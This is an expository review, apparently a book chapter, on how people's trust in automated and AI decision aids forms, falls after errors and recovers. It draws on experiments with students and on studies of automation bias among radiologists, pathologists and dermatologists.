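An explanation of why the program errs might be that it looks for contrasts, so it can mistake the shadow of a tree for a person. Someone who knows this will not take a false alarm as a sign that the program is broken. But they still will not know how many errors to expect, because the same explanation fits a program that is wrong on 10% of slides and one that is wrong on 40%.

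An explanation is more useful if it helps people recognise when the system is likely to fail, as the correct description of the cruise control did. The students had only three quarters of a second to search a hillside, which left them little time to check for misleading shadows, so an explanation could do little more than reassure them. Adding the error rate might help, although the students who knew that their aid was right only 60% of the time made poor use of the figure.

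### The perfect automation schema

To explain the students' behaviour, Dzindolet's group proposed that people have a "perfect automation" schema, a mental template that leads them to expect machines not to make mistakes. Spain (2009), in *The Effects of Automation Expertise, System Confidence, and Image Quality on Trust*, adds that people remember errors easily because they clash with this expectation, and so come to think the machine is less reliable than it is.

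The schema predicts both over-reliance and rejection. A person who expects the machine to be perfect has no reason to check its answers before the first error. That error then contradicts the expectation, whereas people already expect a fellow student to miss some soldiers.

The researchers inferred the schema from the 2002 experiments without measuring it, because it would explain why students praised automated aids and then neglected them. *Measuring Individual Differences in the Perfect Automation Schema* (Huber, Lee and colleagues, 2015) presented a questionnaire to measure it directly. According to *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, a paper on a related scale, the questionnaire covers the high expectation that automation will perform well and the all-or-none belief that automation either works perfectly or does not work at all.

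Only the all-or-none belief predicted how far people's trust fell after errors, and the two beliefs were only weakly correlated. An invented example shows how they can come apart. Anna and Ben both expect an aid to be right 97% of the time. Anna is sure that this is simply how accurate it is, so she expects an error every 33 slides or so, and the first one changes nothing. Ben thinks there is a 95% chance that the aid works, in which case it is right 99% of the time, and a 5% chance that it is faulty and right only 60% of the time. After one error, the probability that it is faulty rises to

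(0.05 × 0.4) ÷ (0.05 × 0.4 + 0.95 × 0.01) = 0.020 ÷ 0.0295 = 68%,

and Ben now expects it to be right only about 73% of the time.

Ben is being reasonable, given what he believes about machines. His belief is right for some of them, such as a pocket calculator, which is broken if it gets one sum wrong. He goes wrong by applying it to a program that makes scattered mistakes while working normally. An explanation of why the aid errs would help Ben because it would tell him that working aids make mistakes too.

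If the two beliefs are largely separate, the people who over-rely on the system before its first error may not be the ones who reject it afterward, which undermines the idea that one schema explains both behaviors. The questionnaire is also an imperfect measure, because answers to its items have not agreed well with one another in later use. Other researchers have since revised it.

### When the human adviser is an expert

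The schema also implies that people should lose more trust in a machine that makes an error than in a person who does. Several later studies did not find this.

*Challenging presumed technological superiority when working with (artificial) colleagues* (Rieger, Roesler and Manzey, 2022) reports three experiments with a total of 823 people. Participants made decisions about loans, judged the amount of malignant cells in simulated X-ray scans or estimated the reactivity of chemical containers. Each received recommendations that they believed came from an artificial intelligence, a conventional decision support system or a human expert. For half of them, one recommendation was obviously wrong. The table gives average trust afterwards.

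| Task | Human expert | AI | Decision support system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loans | 84.7 | 76.4 | 78.3 |
| X-ray scans | 82.6 | 65.7 | 69.6 |
| Chemical containers | 78.8 | 66.8 | 67.1 |

People trusted the human expert most in every task. Errors generally lowered trust, but the researchers found no sign that people forgave the human more readily. Each combination of task, adviser and error had only about 46 people, so a single experiment could have missed a modest difference. The reliability ratings also fit the schema poorly. In the loan task, people who had seen no errors still rated their adviser only 86% reliable on average, whether it was a machine or a person.

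Preferences changed when participants imagined being judged themselves. They were more willing to leave a decision about their own loan entirely to either machine than to the human expert, perhaps because they expected machines to be more impartial.

The human adviser in this research was an expert, but in the soldier experiments it was the previous student. Rieger, Kugler and colleagues (2023), in *The (Im)perfect Automation Schema*, tested whether this difference explains the conflicting results by giving people an AI, a human expert or a human novice as their adviser on simulated X-rays. Trust was highest for the expert, lower for the AI and lowest for the novice. So the older finding that people initially trust machines more than humans seems to depend on which humans the researchers chose. Trust fell after errors and recovered when the advice was perfect again, but it fell no further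 for the AI than for either human.

Two studies found the opposite of what the schema predicts. Ross (2008), in *Moderators Of Trust And Reliance Across Multiple Decision Aids*, had people search an office building through video from unmanned vehicles, with recommendations from teammates they believed to be human or robotic. After an obvious error, they were less likely to agree with a human teammate than with a robot that had made the same error. Guo (2026), in *Comparing Trust Development in Human and Robot Collaboration*, had people build block structures guided by a robot or a person, who gave wrong instructions in the second round. Participants trusted the robot less at first, but lost more trust in the person after the mistake. After an apology, an explanation and a promise, only trust in the robot returned to its starting level.

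A simpler rule, that trust falls furthest in whichever adviser people expected most of, fits most of these studies but not all. It fits the soldier experiments, where students expected more of the machine, and Guo's, where participants trusted the person more. It would also fit the luggage screeners, who turned away from an unreliable "expert" program more than from a human expert. It doesn't fit the 2023 X-ray experiment, where the human expert began with the most trust but lost no more than the others.

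The evidence therefore supports a narrower claim than the schema's name suggests. Around the year 2000, students expected a program to be far more accurate than another student, and seeing it err made them distrust it. The evidence that people in general forgive humans but not machines is much weaker.

### Automation bias and algorithm aversion

In a 2015 paper with five experiments, Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey used the term "algorithm aversion" for people's rejection of a superior machine in forecasting. In some of the experiments, people used details from business students' applications to predict how well the students had done. Some participants first watched a statistical model make such predictions and learned how each one turned out. Others watched a human forecaster or made predictions themselves, some saw both the model's and the human's predictions, and a control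 group saw neither. Participants then chose whether their pay would depend on the model's later predictions or on a human's.

People who had seen the model perform were less likely to choose it, even if they had also seen it beat the human. The coupon experiment had no control group. All of the students choosing between their own answers and the program's had already seen the program's answers, so some of the 81% may have preferred their own from the start. In the forecasting experiments, the difference between the groups must have come from watching the model perform, including its errors. Dietvorst and his co-authors concluded that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human who makes the same mistake. The X-ray experiments did not support this claim for AI advice.

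Automation bias and algorithm aversion mostly describe different situations, though they can look contradictory. In experiments on automation bias, people usually receive advice case by case and do not learn whether it was right. In experiments on algorithm aversion, they see the machine's errors and then decide whether to rely on it at all. The same person can therefore over-rely on a system for months and then reject it after the first error they notice.

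People have to notice a system's errors before they lose trust in it. Someone who over-relies on the system and doesn't check its advice seldom catches a mistake, so their trust stays high however often the system is wrong. Even people who see a failure may keep relying on the system, as when people followed the Georgia Tech robot out of a smoky building after seeing it get lost.

People who distrust a system can still follow its errors, as some of Goddard's family doctors did. A doctor who would never let a program make all prescribing decisions may still accept its suggestion in an unfamiliar case. Another doctor who has seen it make an obvious mistake about a familiar drug may ignore it from then on, even when it is right.

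## Recognition tests scored trial by trial: how trust rises and falls with experience

The hidden-soldier research compared trust before and after a long series of slides, which shows how trust changed overall but not how a single error affected it. To measure the effect of one error, researchers have to ask people about their trust after every piece of advice.

### A rating after every answer

Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021), in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, measured trust after each trial of a memory test. They showed 75 people 150 pictures for two seconds each, then made the test harder by having them write about famous people for four minutes. In each of 40 trials, participants saw two pictures and picked the one they remembered. A program then recommended one of the two, and they made a final choice. After seeing whether that choice was correct, they marked their trust in the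 program on a line, which the researchers converted to a scale from 0 to 100. The program was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, depending on the group, but participants knew only that it was imperfect.

The person's first answer, the program's advice and the person's final answer could each be right or wrong, which makes eight combinations. Two hardly ever occurred, because people who already agreed with the program had no reason to change their answer.

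| First answer | Program's advice | Final answer | Average change in trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | +1.9 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | +1.6 |
| Right | Right | Right | +1.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | −3.7 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | −4.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | −5.0 |

Averaged across the rows, a success raised trust by about 1.6 points and a failure lowered it by about 4.3, so it took nearly three successes to make up for one failure. The size of these changes did not depend on the program's reliability. People with the 90% program ended with trust of 82, compared with 57 for the 70% program, because they saw fewer failures.

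The bottom row shows the negative switches, which 63 of the 75 people made at least once. Trust fell most after these. Yang and colleagues attribute this to outcome bias, because trust fell by only 3.7 points when people ignored advice that was just as wrong. However, people may be more likely to follow wrong advice when they trust the program more, so their trust has further to fall.

The researchers also consider it irrational that correct advice raised trust more when the person's first answer was wrong (1.9 points) than when it was right (1.2). This reaction is easier to defend, because people deciding whether to rely on a program need to know whether it does better than they do, and they learn most about that when it is right and they are wrong.

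### Trust as two running totals

In a simple model by Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, a person keeps a total *a* for good experiences with a system and a total *b* for bad ones, and

trust = *a* ÷ (*a* + *b*).

Each success adds an amount *s* to *a*, and each failure adds an amount *f* to *b*. (Strictly, the model treats trust as a probability distribution, and this ratio is its average.) Initial trust is determined by the nonzero starting values of *a* and *b*, which represent what the person believes before any experience.

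Suppose a failure counts twice as much as a success (*s* = 1, *f* = 2). Two people start with trust of 0.90, but one holds that trust firmly (*a* = 9, *b* = 1) and the other loosely (*a* = 1.8, *b* = 0.2).

| | Firm belief | Loose belief |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 9 ÷ 10 = 0.90 | 1.8 ÷ 2 = 0.90 |
| After one failure | 9 ÷ 12 = 0.75 | 1.8 ÷ 4 = 0.45 |
| After 5 successes | 14 ÷ 17 = 0.82 | 6.8 ÷ 9 = 0.76 |
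| After 18 successes | 27 ÷ 30 = 0.90 | 19.8 ÷ 22 = 0.90 |

The loose belief falls three times as far but recovers faster, and both people need 18 successes to get back to 0.90. Trust of 0.90 requires *a* to be nine times *b*, so a failure that adds 2 to *b* takes 18 successes to offset, whatever the totals were before. Someone whose trust started at 0.60 would need only three successes to get back to that level.

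The example suggests that framing can affect how firmly people hold a belief about a system as well as how much they trust it. A doctor who reads "specialist" on a program's box and a doctor who reads that it was right in 900 of 1,000 test cases might both expect it to be right 90% of the time, and a questionnaire on initial trust would give the same result for both. But the first doctor's belief is probably based on little evidence and could fall sharply after one error. The second doctor would barely react, which is sensible if the test results apply to the doctor's own patients. If they don't, the firm belief is more dangerous because it will take many errors to correct.

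An explanation of why a program errs, which raised trust in the hidden-soldier research, could work in this model by reducing *f*.

### Do failures really count for more?

Trust can fall further after a failure than it rises after a success even if the two count equally, because someone who expects a program to be right learns little from seeing it succeed. With *s* and *f* both set to 1, the firm believer's trust rises from 0.90 to 0.91 after a success or falls from 0.90 to 0.82 after a failure. The three-to-one ratio in the memory test is therefore not enough to show that people give failures extra weight.

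It is more informative to look at where trust settles. For a program that is right a share *r* of the time, the model's long-run level is

*r* × *s* ÷ (*r* × *s* + (1 − *r*) × *f*).

With equal weights this is simply *r*, the program's reliability. If failures count for more, trust settles below it.

| Program's reliability | Long-run trust, equal weights | Long-run trust, failures count double | Trust after the 40-trial memory test |
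|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.74 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.82 |

In all three groups, trust ended below the program's reliability, which fits the idea that failures affect trust more than successes do. This is only rough evidence, because 40 trials may be too few for trust to settle, and a mark 82% of the way along a line towards "I trust it completely" doesn't necessarily mean that the person expects the program to be right 82% of the time.

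### How well the model predicts trust

Guo and Yang tested the model on 39 people who each did 100 trials, steering four simulated drones while a detector looked for threats in the drones' pictures. They predicted each person's trust from the other 38 people's data, the person's own first ten ratings and every tenth rating after that. The typical error was 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.101 and 0.139 for two older models.

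The older models were at a disadvantage because the researchers had removed some of the information these models normally use. The researchers also did not compare the models with the simplest rule, which assumes that trust has not changed since the last rating. That rule might have done well, since most people's trust varied early on and then settled.

Some people did not fit the model. Guo and Yang call those whose trust kept swinging up and down "oscillators", and those whose trust was always low "disbelievers". Four people reported very low trust almost throughout, so the detector's successes did little to raise their trust. A follow-up study, *Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics* (2024), reports that disbelievers are the least likely to follow the detector's recommendations blindly. Its researchers could predict a person's type from personal characteristics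 with 70% accuracy, though this would be less impressive if most people belonged to one type.

The model also assumes that the system's ability never changes and that people see at once whether it succeeded or failed. In the model, the order of events doesn't affect trust. Ten successes followed by a failure produce the same trust as a failure followed by ten successes, because the totals are the same.

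### Early, late and scattered errors

When an aid makes its errors seems to affect how much people trust it. Sanchez (2006), in *Factors That Affect Trust and Reliance On An Automated Aid*, had people operate a simulated farm vehicle with an imperfect collision-warning system. Its errors came in the first half of the session, in the second half or throughout. The more recent the errors were, the lower people rated their trust and the system's reliability.

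The first-failure effect suggests the opposite. *Learning From the Slips of Others*, a study of brain activity and trust, reports that the first failure strongly anchors how people deal with the system afterwards. The two-total model produces something similar without an anchor. In the example above, the first failure lowers the loose believer's trust by 45 points out of 100. A second failure after the 18 successes would lower it by only about 8, because by then the belief rests on more experience. But once those successes have accumulated, the first failure has no special influence in the model, whereas an anchor would continue to keep trust lower.

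Earlier studies disagree on whether early or late failures damage trust more, and Ebinger and colleagues attribute this to how the researchers measured trust. A study that used a questionnaire at the end found late failures worse, while one that added up the changes in trust people reported during the session found early failures worse.

Both results could come from the same behaviour. Suppose someone rates their trust ten times, normally at 6. After a failure the rating drops to 3, then rises by one point per rating until it is back at 6. If the failure comes just before the second rating, the ratings total 54 and the last one is 6. If it comes just before the tenth, they total 57 and the last one is 3. The early failure looks worse when judged by the total, and the late one when judged by the final rating, although the person reacted the same way to both.

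In their own driving experiment, Ebinger and colleagues asked about trust eight times per drive and found that the timing of the failure made no difference. This counts against a strong first-failure effect, but not decisively, because each group had only about 20 people. Everyone had also already completed two drives with the system, so even the "early" failure came after half an hour of experience.

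*How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?* (Strickland, Farrell and colleagues, 2024) compared several models of learning using data from 240 students. The students classified ships with a program's help, learned the correct answer each time and estimated how likely the program was to be right next time. The program's reliability changed without warning in most versions of the experiment.

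In every version, a model much like Guo and Yang's, but with equal weights for successes and failures, best described at most 9% of the students for whom one model was clearly best. It failed mainly because it gives old and recent experience the same weight, as Guo and Yang's model also does.

The model that did best overall has a slow and a fast estimate. After each answer, both move part of the way towards 1 if the program was right or towards 0 if it was wrong. The person normally goes by the slow estimate but switches to the fast one when the two are far apart.

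With values close to those Strickland and colleagues estimated, the slow estimate moves 3% of the way toward each new outcome, the fast one moves 35%, and the person switches to the fast one when the two differ by more than 0.3. Suppose both start at 0.80. After one error they are 0.78 and 0.52, close enough that the person stays with 0.78. After a second error in a row they are 0.75 and 0.34, so the person's estimate drops to 0.34. If the next answer is right, the gap narrows enough that the person's estimate returns to 0.76.

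In this model, two errors close together immediately lower estimated reliability much more than the same two errors far apart. The drop is also brief, whereas an anchor would have a lasting effect. But students varied a great deal. In the version where reliability dropped only slightly and then recovered, a model with no learning best described 47% of the students with a clear result. The students were also estimating reliability, which is a large part of trust but not all of it.

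### Programs that get better or worse

The strongest evidence for a lasting effect of early experience comes from studies of programs whose reliability changes. In *Trust with increasing and decreasing reliability*, Rittenberg, Holland and colleagues (2024) had 98 people judge 300 images of blue and orange squares, each with a 51% majority of one colour. A program gave its recommendation before each image appeared. Its reliability fell in steps from 100% to 50% for one group and rose from 50% to 100% for the other. In a second experiment, a further 49 people used a program whose reliability began at 70% and reached 100% halfway through.

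| Program's reliability | Trust |
|---|---|
| Fell from 100% to 50% | Rose at first, then declined after a delay |
| Rose from 50% to 100% | Declined throughout |
| Rose from 70% to 100% | Rose until the program reached 100%, then levelled off |

In the middle group, trust kept falling even after the program had become perfect, as one of the researchers also points out in the article *Most people don't trust automation*. When there are two possible answers, a program that is right 50% of the time is no better than a coin toss. Rittenberg and colleagues conclude that people should not start using automation until it is reliable enough.

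That is good advice, but a bad start may not be the full explanation. During the first 50 images, people with the 70% program trusted it less than people with the 50% program trusted theirs. If a poor first impression had ruined trust in the 50% program, we would expect the opposite. The two groups also came from separate experiments, so they may have differed in other ways.

People in the group kept using the program's advice even as their trust in it fell. Their own accuracy rose as the program's accuracy improved from 50% to 100%, so they must still have relied on it for at least some images.

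Unlike in the memory test, nobody told participants whether they or the program had been right. They could judge the program only by whether it agreed with what they thought they had seen, and because the majority was only 51%, they must often have been mistaken. Even a perfect program would have seemed to make errors. This could have slowed the recovery of trust, although it doesn't explain why trust rose in the group that began at 70%. People who were more confident in their own judgement adjusted their trust more as the program's reliability changed, perhaps because they felt able to tell when it was wrong.

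### Errors that nobody notices

In most real work, people find out whether advice was wrong only if they check it. In the two-total model, the effect of checking less depends on how people count unchecked answers.

Take a program that is right 80% of the time, with failures again counting double. Someone who catches every error ends up with trust of 0.67. Now suppose they check one answer in four and count every unchecked answer as a success. Out of 100 answers, they count 95 successes (80 real ones and 15 unnoticed errors) and 5 failures. Their trust settles at

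95 ÷ (95 + 5 × 2) = 0.90.

If this higher trust leads them to check only one answer in ten, it rises to 0.96. The program has not improved at all.

Someone who checks a random quarter of the answers and draws no conclusion from the rest would still reach 0.67, but would take four times as long. The danger therefore comes from treating a lack of visible errors as evidence of success. A radiologist, for example, could easily make this mistake after a long run of advice that seemed correct.

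Some failures are visible without checking. In Ebinger and colleagues' experiment, the car swerved into the next lane for about 20 seconds, and drivers immediately watched the road more. A wrong dose on a prescription does not attract attention in this way. Experiments that give participants the right answer after every trial help measure how people learn from errors, but people probably learn less in ordinary use than these experiments suggest.

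### From one task to the next

Experience can also mislead people when they turn to a different task. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) had 240 people work with one AI assistant on three tasks in random order, with ten questions each. The researchers scripted its answers to be right 30% of the time at finding grammar errors, 60% at planning trips and 90% at answering questions about pictures. For each question, participants chose whether to answer themselves or let the AI answer, then saw the correct answer and estimated the chance that the AI would be right next time.

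People's beliefs partly carried over from one task to the next. For every ten points higher their estimate was at the end of one task, it was three to four points higher at the start of the next. Someone who finished at 85% would therefore start the next task about 15 to 20 points above someone who finished at 35%.

This correlation could partly reflect temperament, because optimistic people may give high estimates for every task. Biswas and colleagues got better evidence by leaving people's previous estimates out of the analysis. They found that the AI's actual accuracy on one task predicted people's starting estimates for the next. Optimism cannot explain this, because the tasks came in random order.

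The researchers treat any carry-over of trust between unrelated tasks as irrational. This is too strict, because success at one task can be some evidence that a system is good in general. But it was a poor guide here because the AI's accuracy ranged from 30% to 90%. People's trust lacked what Lee and See call functional specificity, meaning it did not distinguish enough between the AI's abilities at different tasks.

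Participants corrected these beliefs only slowly as they gained experience. Before each task, they said what they would believe about the AI if its next answer were right and if it were wrong. The researchers used these responses to work out how firmly each person held their starting belief, and so how far it should move after each of the AI's answers. The actual changes were about half that size. Some of the shortfall may come from careless responses to the hypothetical questions, since errors in that measure would also make people seem to react too little.

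People who thought the AI was more accurate were more likely to let it answer, while those more confident in their own ability were less likely to, as Lee and Moray's trade-off predicts. A good experience with the AI on one task can therefore increase reliance on it in the next, as a flattering introduction can.

Researchers could also use the hypothetical questions as a practical test of whether framing affects how firmly people hold a belief. They could give people different introductions to the same system and, before it has given any advice, ask how far one wrong answer would lower their estimate. Under equal weights, the firm believer in the earlier example would expect to drop from 90% to 82%, and the loose believer to 60%.

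## Radiologists and pathologists: wrong advice after a run of correct advice

A program that reads medical images may get many cases right before a doctor sees it get one wrong. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) simulated this on a small scale in *Automation Bias in Mammography*. They had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from a sham AI presented as a new product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

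The radiologists had to assign each mammogram a category from BI-RADS, a standard scale for breast images that helps doctors decide what to do next. The table combines the results with details of the three groups from Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias and Mammography Assessment*.

| Radiologists | Average experience with mammograms | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
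|---|---|---|---|
| 11 inexperienced | 5 months | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| 11 moderately experienced | 13 months | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| 5 very experienced | almost 11 years | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Radiologists who had read mammograms for five months did about as well as those with a decade of experience when the suggestions they received were correct. When the suggestions were wrong, even the most experienced group read fewer than half of the mammograms correctly.

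These falls in accuracy overstate the harm from wrong suggestions, because they also include the help radiologists got from correct ones. Nobody read any mammograms without the AI, so there is no baseline for separating the two. If inexperienced radiologists would have got 50% right alone, help and harm would each account for about 30 points of their 60-point difference. The comparison also assumes that the 12 mammograms with wrong suggestions were no harder than the rest.

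A radiologist could also choose a wrong category that differed from the AI's, so Dratsch and colleagues scored how strongly each group followed suggestions that were too high. The inexperienced radiologists averaged 4.0, the moderately experienced 2.4 and the very experienced 1.2.

### What the ten correct cases were for

The first ten cases served to make the AI credible, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*. The researchers worry that radiologists who come to trust an AI may "stop critically engaging with the AI results and start mindlessly following them" (quoted in Health Imaging's *How 'mindlessly' following AI guidance impacts radiologist performance*).

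The experiment cannot show whether this happened, because all 27 radiologists read the ten correct cases first. They might have followed the wrong suggestions just as often without seeing those cases. Before seeing any of its answers, the students in Dzindolet's study expected a program to find hidden soldiers almost every time, and radiologists may also trust a new AI from the start.

Under the two-total model of trust, the run of correct advice would raise some people's trust much more than others'. Suppose a sceptic begins with trust of 0.50 (*a* = 1, *b* = 1) and an enthusiast with 0.90 (*a* = 1.8, *b* = 0.2). After ten successes, the sceptic's trust is 11 ÷ 12 = 0.92 and the enthusiast's is 11.8 ÷ 12 = 0.98. A short run of correct advice could therefore nearly erase a large difference in initial trust, including one that came from framing.

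This assumes that people can tell the advice was correct, which the inexperienced radiologists may have found hard. They rated their own skill at a median of 2 out of 10 and the AI's accuracy at 9, although only 38 of its 50 suggestions were correct.

To measure the effect of the run of correct advice, researchers would need to have some radiologists start with the mixed cases. A third group working without AI would show how much harm the wrong suggestions did.

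### Counting tumour cells

Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, did collect answers without AI. Their participants were 25 pathologists, two trainees and one other member of pathology staff. Each estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, then repeated the task two weeks later with an AI's estimate on the screen. In each round, a countdown gave them ten seconds per image for half of the images.

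This was a real AI, and it was highly accurate on only about half of the images. The researchers had trained it on one collection of breast cancer images and took many of the test images from other collections.

To count negative switches, the researchers needed a line between right and wrong answers. They set it at 25% tumour cells, the minimum for one method of DNA sequencing, and counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the same side as the true figure. In 67 of the 560 estimates made with AI, participants crossed the line to the AI's side, going from wrong to right in 29 cases and from right to wrong in 38.

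The 38 negative switches are 7% of all the estimates, within the range of 6 to 11% in the studies Goddard reviewed. All these percentages are based on totals that include cases where the advice was right. If the AI was on the wrong side of the line for, say, five of the 20 images, the 38 negative switches would be 27% of the 140 cases with wrong advice.

On average, the AI reduced the error in the estimates from about 14 percentage points to 12. But at the threshold that matters for sequencing, it seems to have changed more answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right. Some of the 38 switches probably had nothing to do with the AI, since people rarely give the same estimate two weeks apart. A group that repeated the task without AI would have shown how many.

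There were 19 negative switches both with and without the time pressure of a countdown. In those cases, the final estimates were further from the truth under time pressure (off by 28 points, compared with 19), and Rosbach and colleagues conclude that the bias became more severe. But with so few cases and such varied errors, that difference could easily be due to chance.

### Anchoring

Anchoring is the tendency to stay too close to the first figure one sees, even if it is irrelevant. To measure the AI's pull on the pathologists, Rosbach and colleagues treated each final estimate as a weighted average:

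final estimate = (1 − *w*) × own first estimate + *w* × AI's estimate.

A weight *w* of 0 means the person ignored the AI, and a weight of 1 means they adopted its figure. If a pathologist first estimates 40%, sees 60% from the AI and settles on 50%, the weight is 0.5. If the true figure is 38%, the AI has moved the pathologist further from the truth, but there is no negative switch because both of the pathologist's estimates are above 25%. If the figures are instead 20%, 40% and 30%, and the truth is 18%, the weight is still 0.5, but there is a negative switch because the pathologist's estimate crosses 25%.

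Rosbach and colleagues estimated the two weights separately and found 0.55 for the pathologists' own first estimates and 0.44 for the AI's. The AI's weight was 0.41 without the countdown and 0.48 with it. A separate measure of reliance also rose under time pressure, which is better evidence of an effect than the handful of negative switches.

Averaging two equally good and independent estimates is usually sensible, so a weight near one half is not necessarily a bias. Rosbach and colleagues cite research finding that people typically give advice a weight of only about 30%. The calculation may also exaggerate the AI's influence. A pathologist who ignored the AI but looked more carefully the second time would tend to move towards the truth, and so often towards the AI's figure.

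More worryingly, the pathologists still gave the AI's estimate a weight of 0.30 when it was further from the truth than their own, compared with 0.74 when it was closer. They could partly tell good advice from bad, but the bad advice still influenced them.

### Experience and confidence among the pathologists

Rosbach and colleagues also looked for personal characteristics that predicted reliance on the AI, which they measured on a scale from 0 to 1. Reliance decreased with professional experience and was about 0.18 lower among people with over 15 years than among those with under five. It was also slightly lower when people had been more confident in their first estimate, and higher when they were more confident in the estimate they made with the AI.

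None of this shows directly who is more prone to automation bias, because the measure counts following good advice as well as bad. It also ignores the direction of a change. Someone who lowers their estimate from 40% to 30% while the AI shows 60% scores 0.25 for reliance, despite moving away from the AI's figure. People whose estimates vary more from day to day will therefore seem more reliant, and they may well be the less experienced ones.

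Relying on the AI may make people confident, which is the reverse of the direction the researchers suggest. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents gave their reasons for revising their readings of mammograms after seeing an AI's output. When they changed the BI-RADS category, they said about equally often that the AI had shown them something they had overlooked and that they trusted it more than themselves. When they changed only their confidence, they mainly cited trust in the AI.

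### Dermatologists who kept their first answer

*Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Küper, 2025) reports an online experiment in which 223 dermatologists, with an average of 15 years' experience, classified images of skin lesions and then reconsidered their answers with advice from an AI. Under-reliance on the advice was a larger problem than over-reliance.

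| First answer and AI's advice | Cases | Changed as a result |
|---|---|---|
| Dermatologist wrong, AI right | 1,384 | 139 corrected (10%) |
| Dermatologist right, AI wrong | 569 | 82 negative switches (14%) |

The 14% in the bottom row covers only cases in which wrong advice could turn a correct answer into a wrong one, so the comparable figure for Goddard's family doctors is roughly a third. The dermatologists also left 1,245 errors uncorrected when the AI was right, and their overall accuracy rose by only about one percentage point.

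Wrong advice changed a larger share of answers than correct advice did. The two rows contain different images, which may explain the difference. A lesion that has already misled a dermatologist may still mislead them after the AI disagrees.

Küper also found that trust in the AI was a statistical mediator: dermatologists who were more inclined to trust technology in general trusted this AI more, which was in turn associated with relying on it more. More experienced dermatologists relied on it less. These links are only correlations.

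Other experts also underuse AI. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found that AI predictions did not improve professional radiologists' performance on average. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of what they had seen themselves.

The second mistake can make agreement seem more informative than it is. Suppose a patient has a 50% chance of having a disease before the X-ray, and a radiologist and an AI each raise that to 70% after seeing the same image. If their evidence were independent, the combined chance would be 0.49 ÷ (0.49 + 0.09) = 84%. If both are reacting to the same shadow, the chance stays close to 70%.

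Several differences could explain why the dermatologists were more cautious than the radiologists reading mammograms. The dermatologists committed to an answer before they saw the advice, most had far more experience than the 22 less experienced radiologists, and the task was different. The ten correct cases may also have made a difference, but comparing separate experiments cannot show how much.

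### Telling radiologists what will go on file

These experiments did not compare different ways of introducing the AI. In *Can incorrect Artificial Intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, Bernstein, Atalay and Dibble (2023) tested whether radiologists' decisions depended on what they believed would happen to the AI's output. Radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays in four sessions and decided whether each patient needed a follow-up CT scan. They worked alone in the first session. In the other three, an experimenter read out a result for each image, supposedly from an AI, of "normal" or "abnormal". These results were wrong for the same 12 images every time.

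In one session, the experimenter said that the AI's results "would not be kept with the patient's file". In the other two, the experimenter said they would be kept, and in one of these the AI also drew a box around anything it classified as abnormal. The table covers only the 12 images for which the AI's results were wrong.

| Session | Cancers missed when the AI said "normal" (4 images) | Unneeded scans when the AI said "abnormal" (8 images) |
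|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2.7% | 51.4% |
| Results deleted | 26.7% | 80.5% |
| Results kept | 33.0% | 86.0% |
| Results kept, with box | 20.7% | 80.5% |

Errors were more common when the radiologists believed the results would be kept, but the difference was statistically significant only for unneeded scans. That difference was 5.5 percentage points, or only about two readings out of 40, and the analysis included five radiologists. The experiment therefore provides little evidence that this kind of framing has an effect, though it does give a reason to study it further.

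If the effect is real, accountability may not always protect against automation bias. In *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram*, from the radiologists' professional society RSNA, Thomas Dratsch suggests making users feel accountable for their own decisions. But a record of the AI's result could make agreeing with it feel safer, because a radiologist who wrongly overrules the AI leaves evidence of the disagreement, which would be more embarrassing than having made the same mistake as the AI.

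The rise in missed cancers from 2.7% may partly reflect how Bernstein and colleagues chose the images for the wrong results. They chose them partly because the radiologists had read them accurately in the first session. Some of those readings were probably lucky, so the radiologists might have missed more of these cancers the second time even without AI. They had missed about 12% of the other 41 cancers when working alone. This problem does not affect the comparison between deleted and kept results, which used the same images.

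In an experiment described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, physicians received the same incorrect advice, labelled as coming from either an AI or a human expert. It reduced their accuracy by a similar amount under both labels. Some of what looks like automation bias may therefore be a general tendency to accept advice when unsure.

Explanations of the AI's output have not helped much either. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports a study in which Sarah Jabbour and colleagues asked 572 clinicians to diagnose patients with acute respiratory failure. The clinicians were 73% accurate without AI and 61.7% accurate with a systematically biased AI. With explanations added to the biased predictions, they were 63.9% accurate, which was not a significant improvement. Two thirds of the clinicians had not known that AI could be biased by patients' demographics, so a simple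 warning would also have been worth testing.

Evidence on marking suspicious areas on images is mixed. Bernstein and colleagues' radiologists missed fewer cancers in the session where boxes marked these areas, but that session always came last, so practice may have helped. RSNA's *Incorrect AI Advice Influences Diagnostic Decisions* (2024) reports a study suggesting that physicians may rely too much on an AI that points to a specific area of an X-ray. A box shows a doctor where to check, but it may also make a false finding more persuasive.

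### Why experience helps only partly

The mammography results are weaker evidence than they appear to be that experience protects radiologists from wrong advice, because there is no baseline for how each group performs without the AI. Suppose inexperienced radiologists would have got 50% right alone and very experienced ones 75%. If wrong suggestions lowered each group's score by 30 points, they would end at 20% and 45%, almost exactly the observed figures. The experienced group would then have been better at reading mammograms but no better at resisting the AI.

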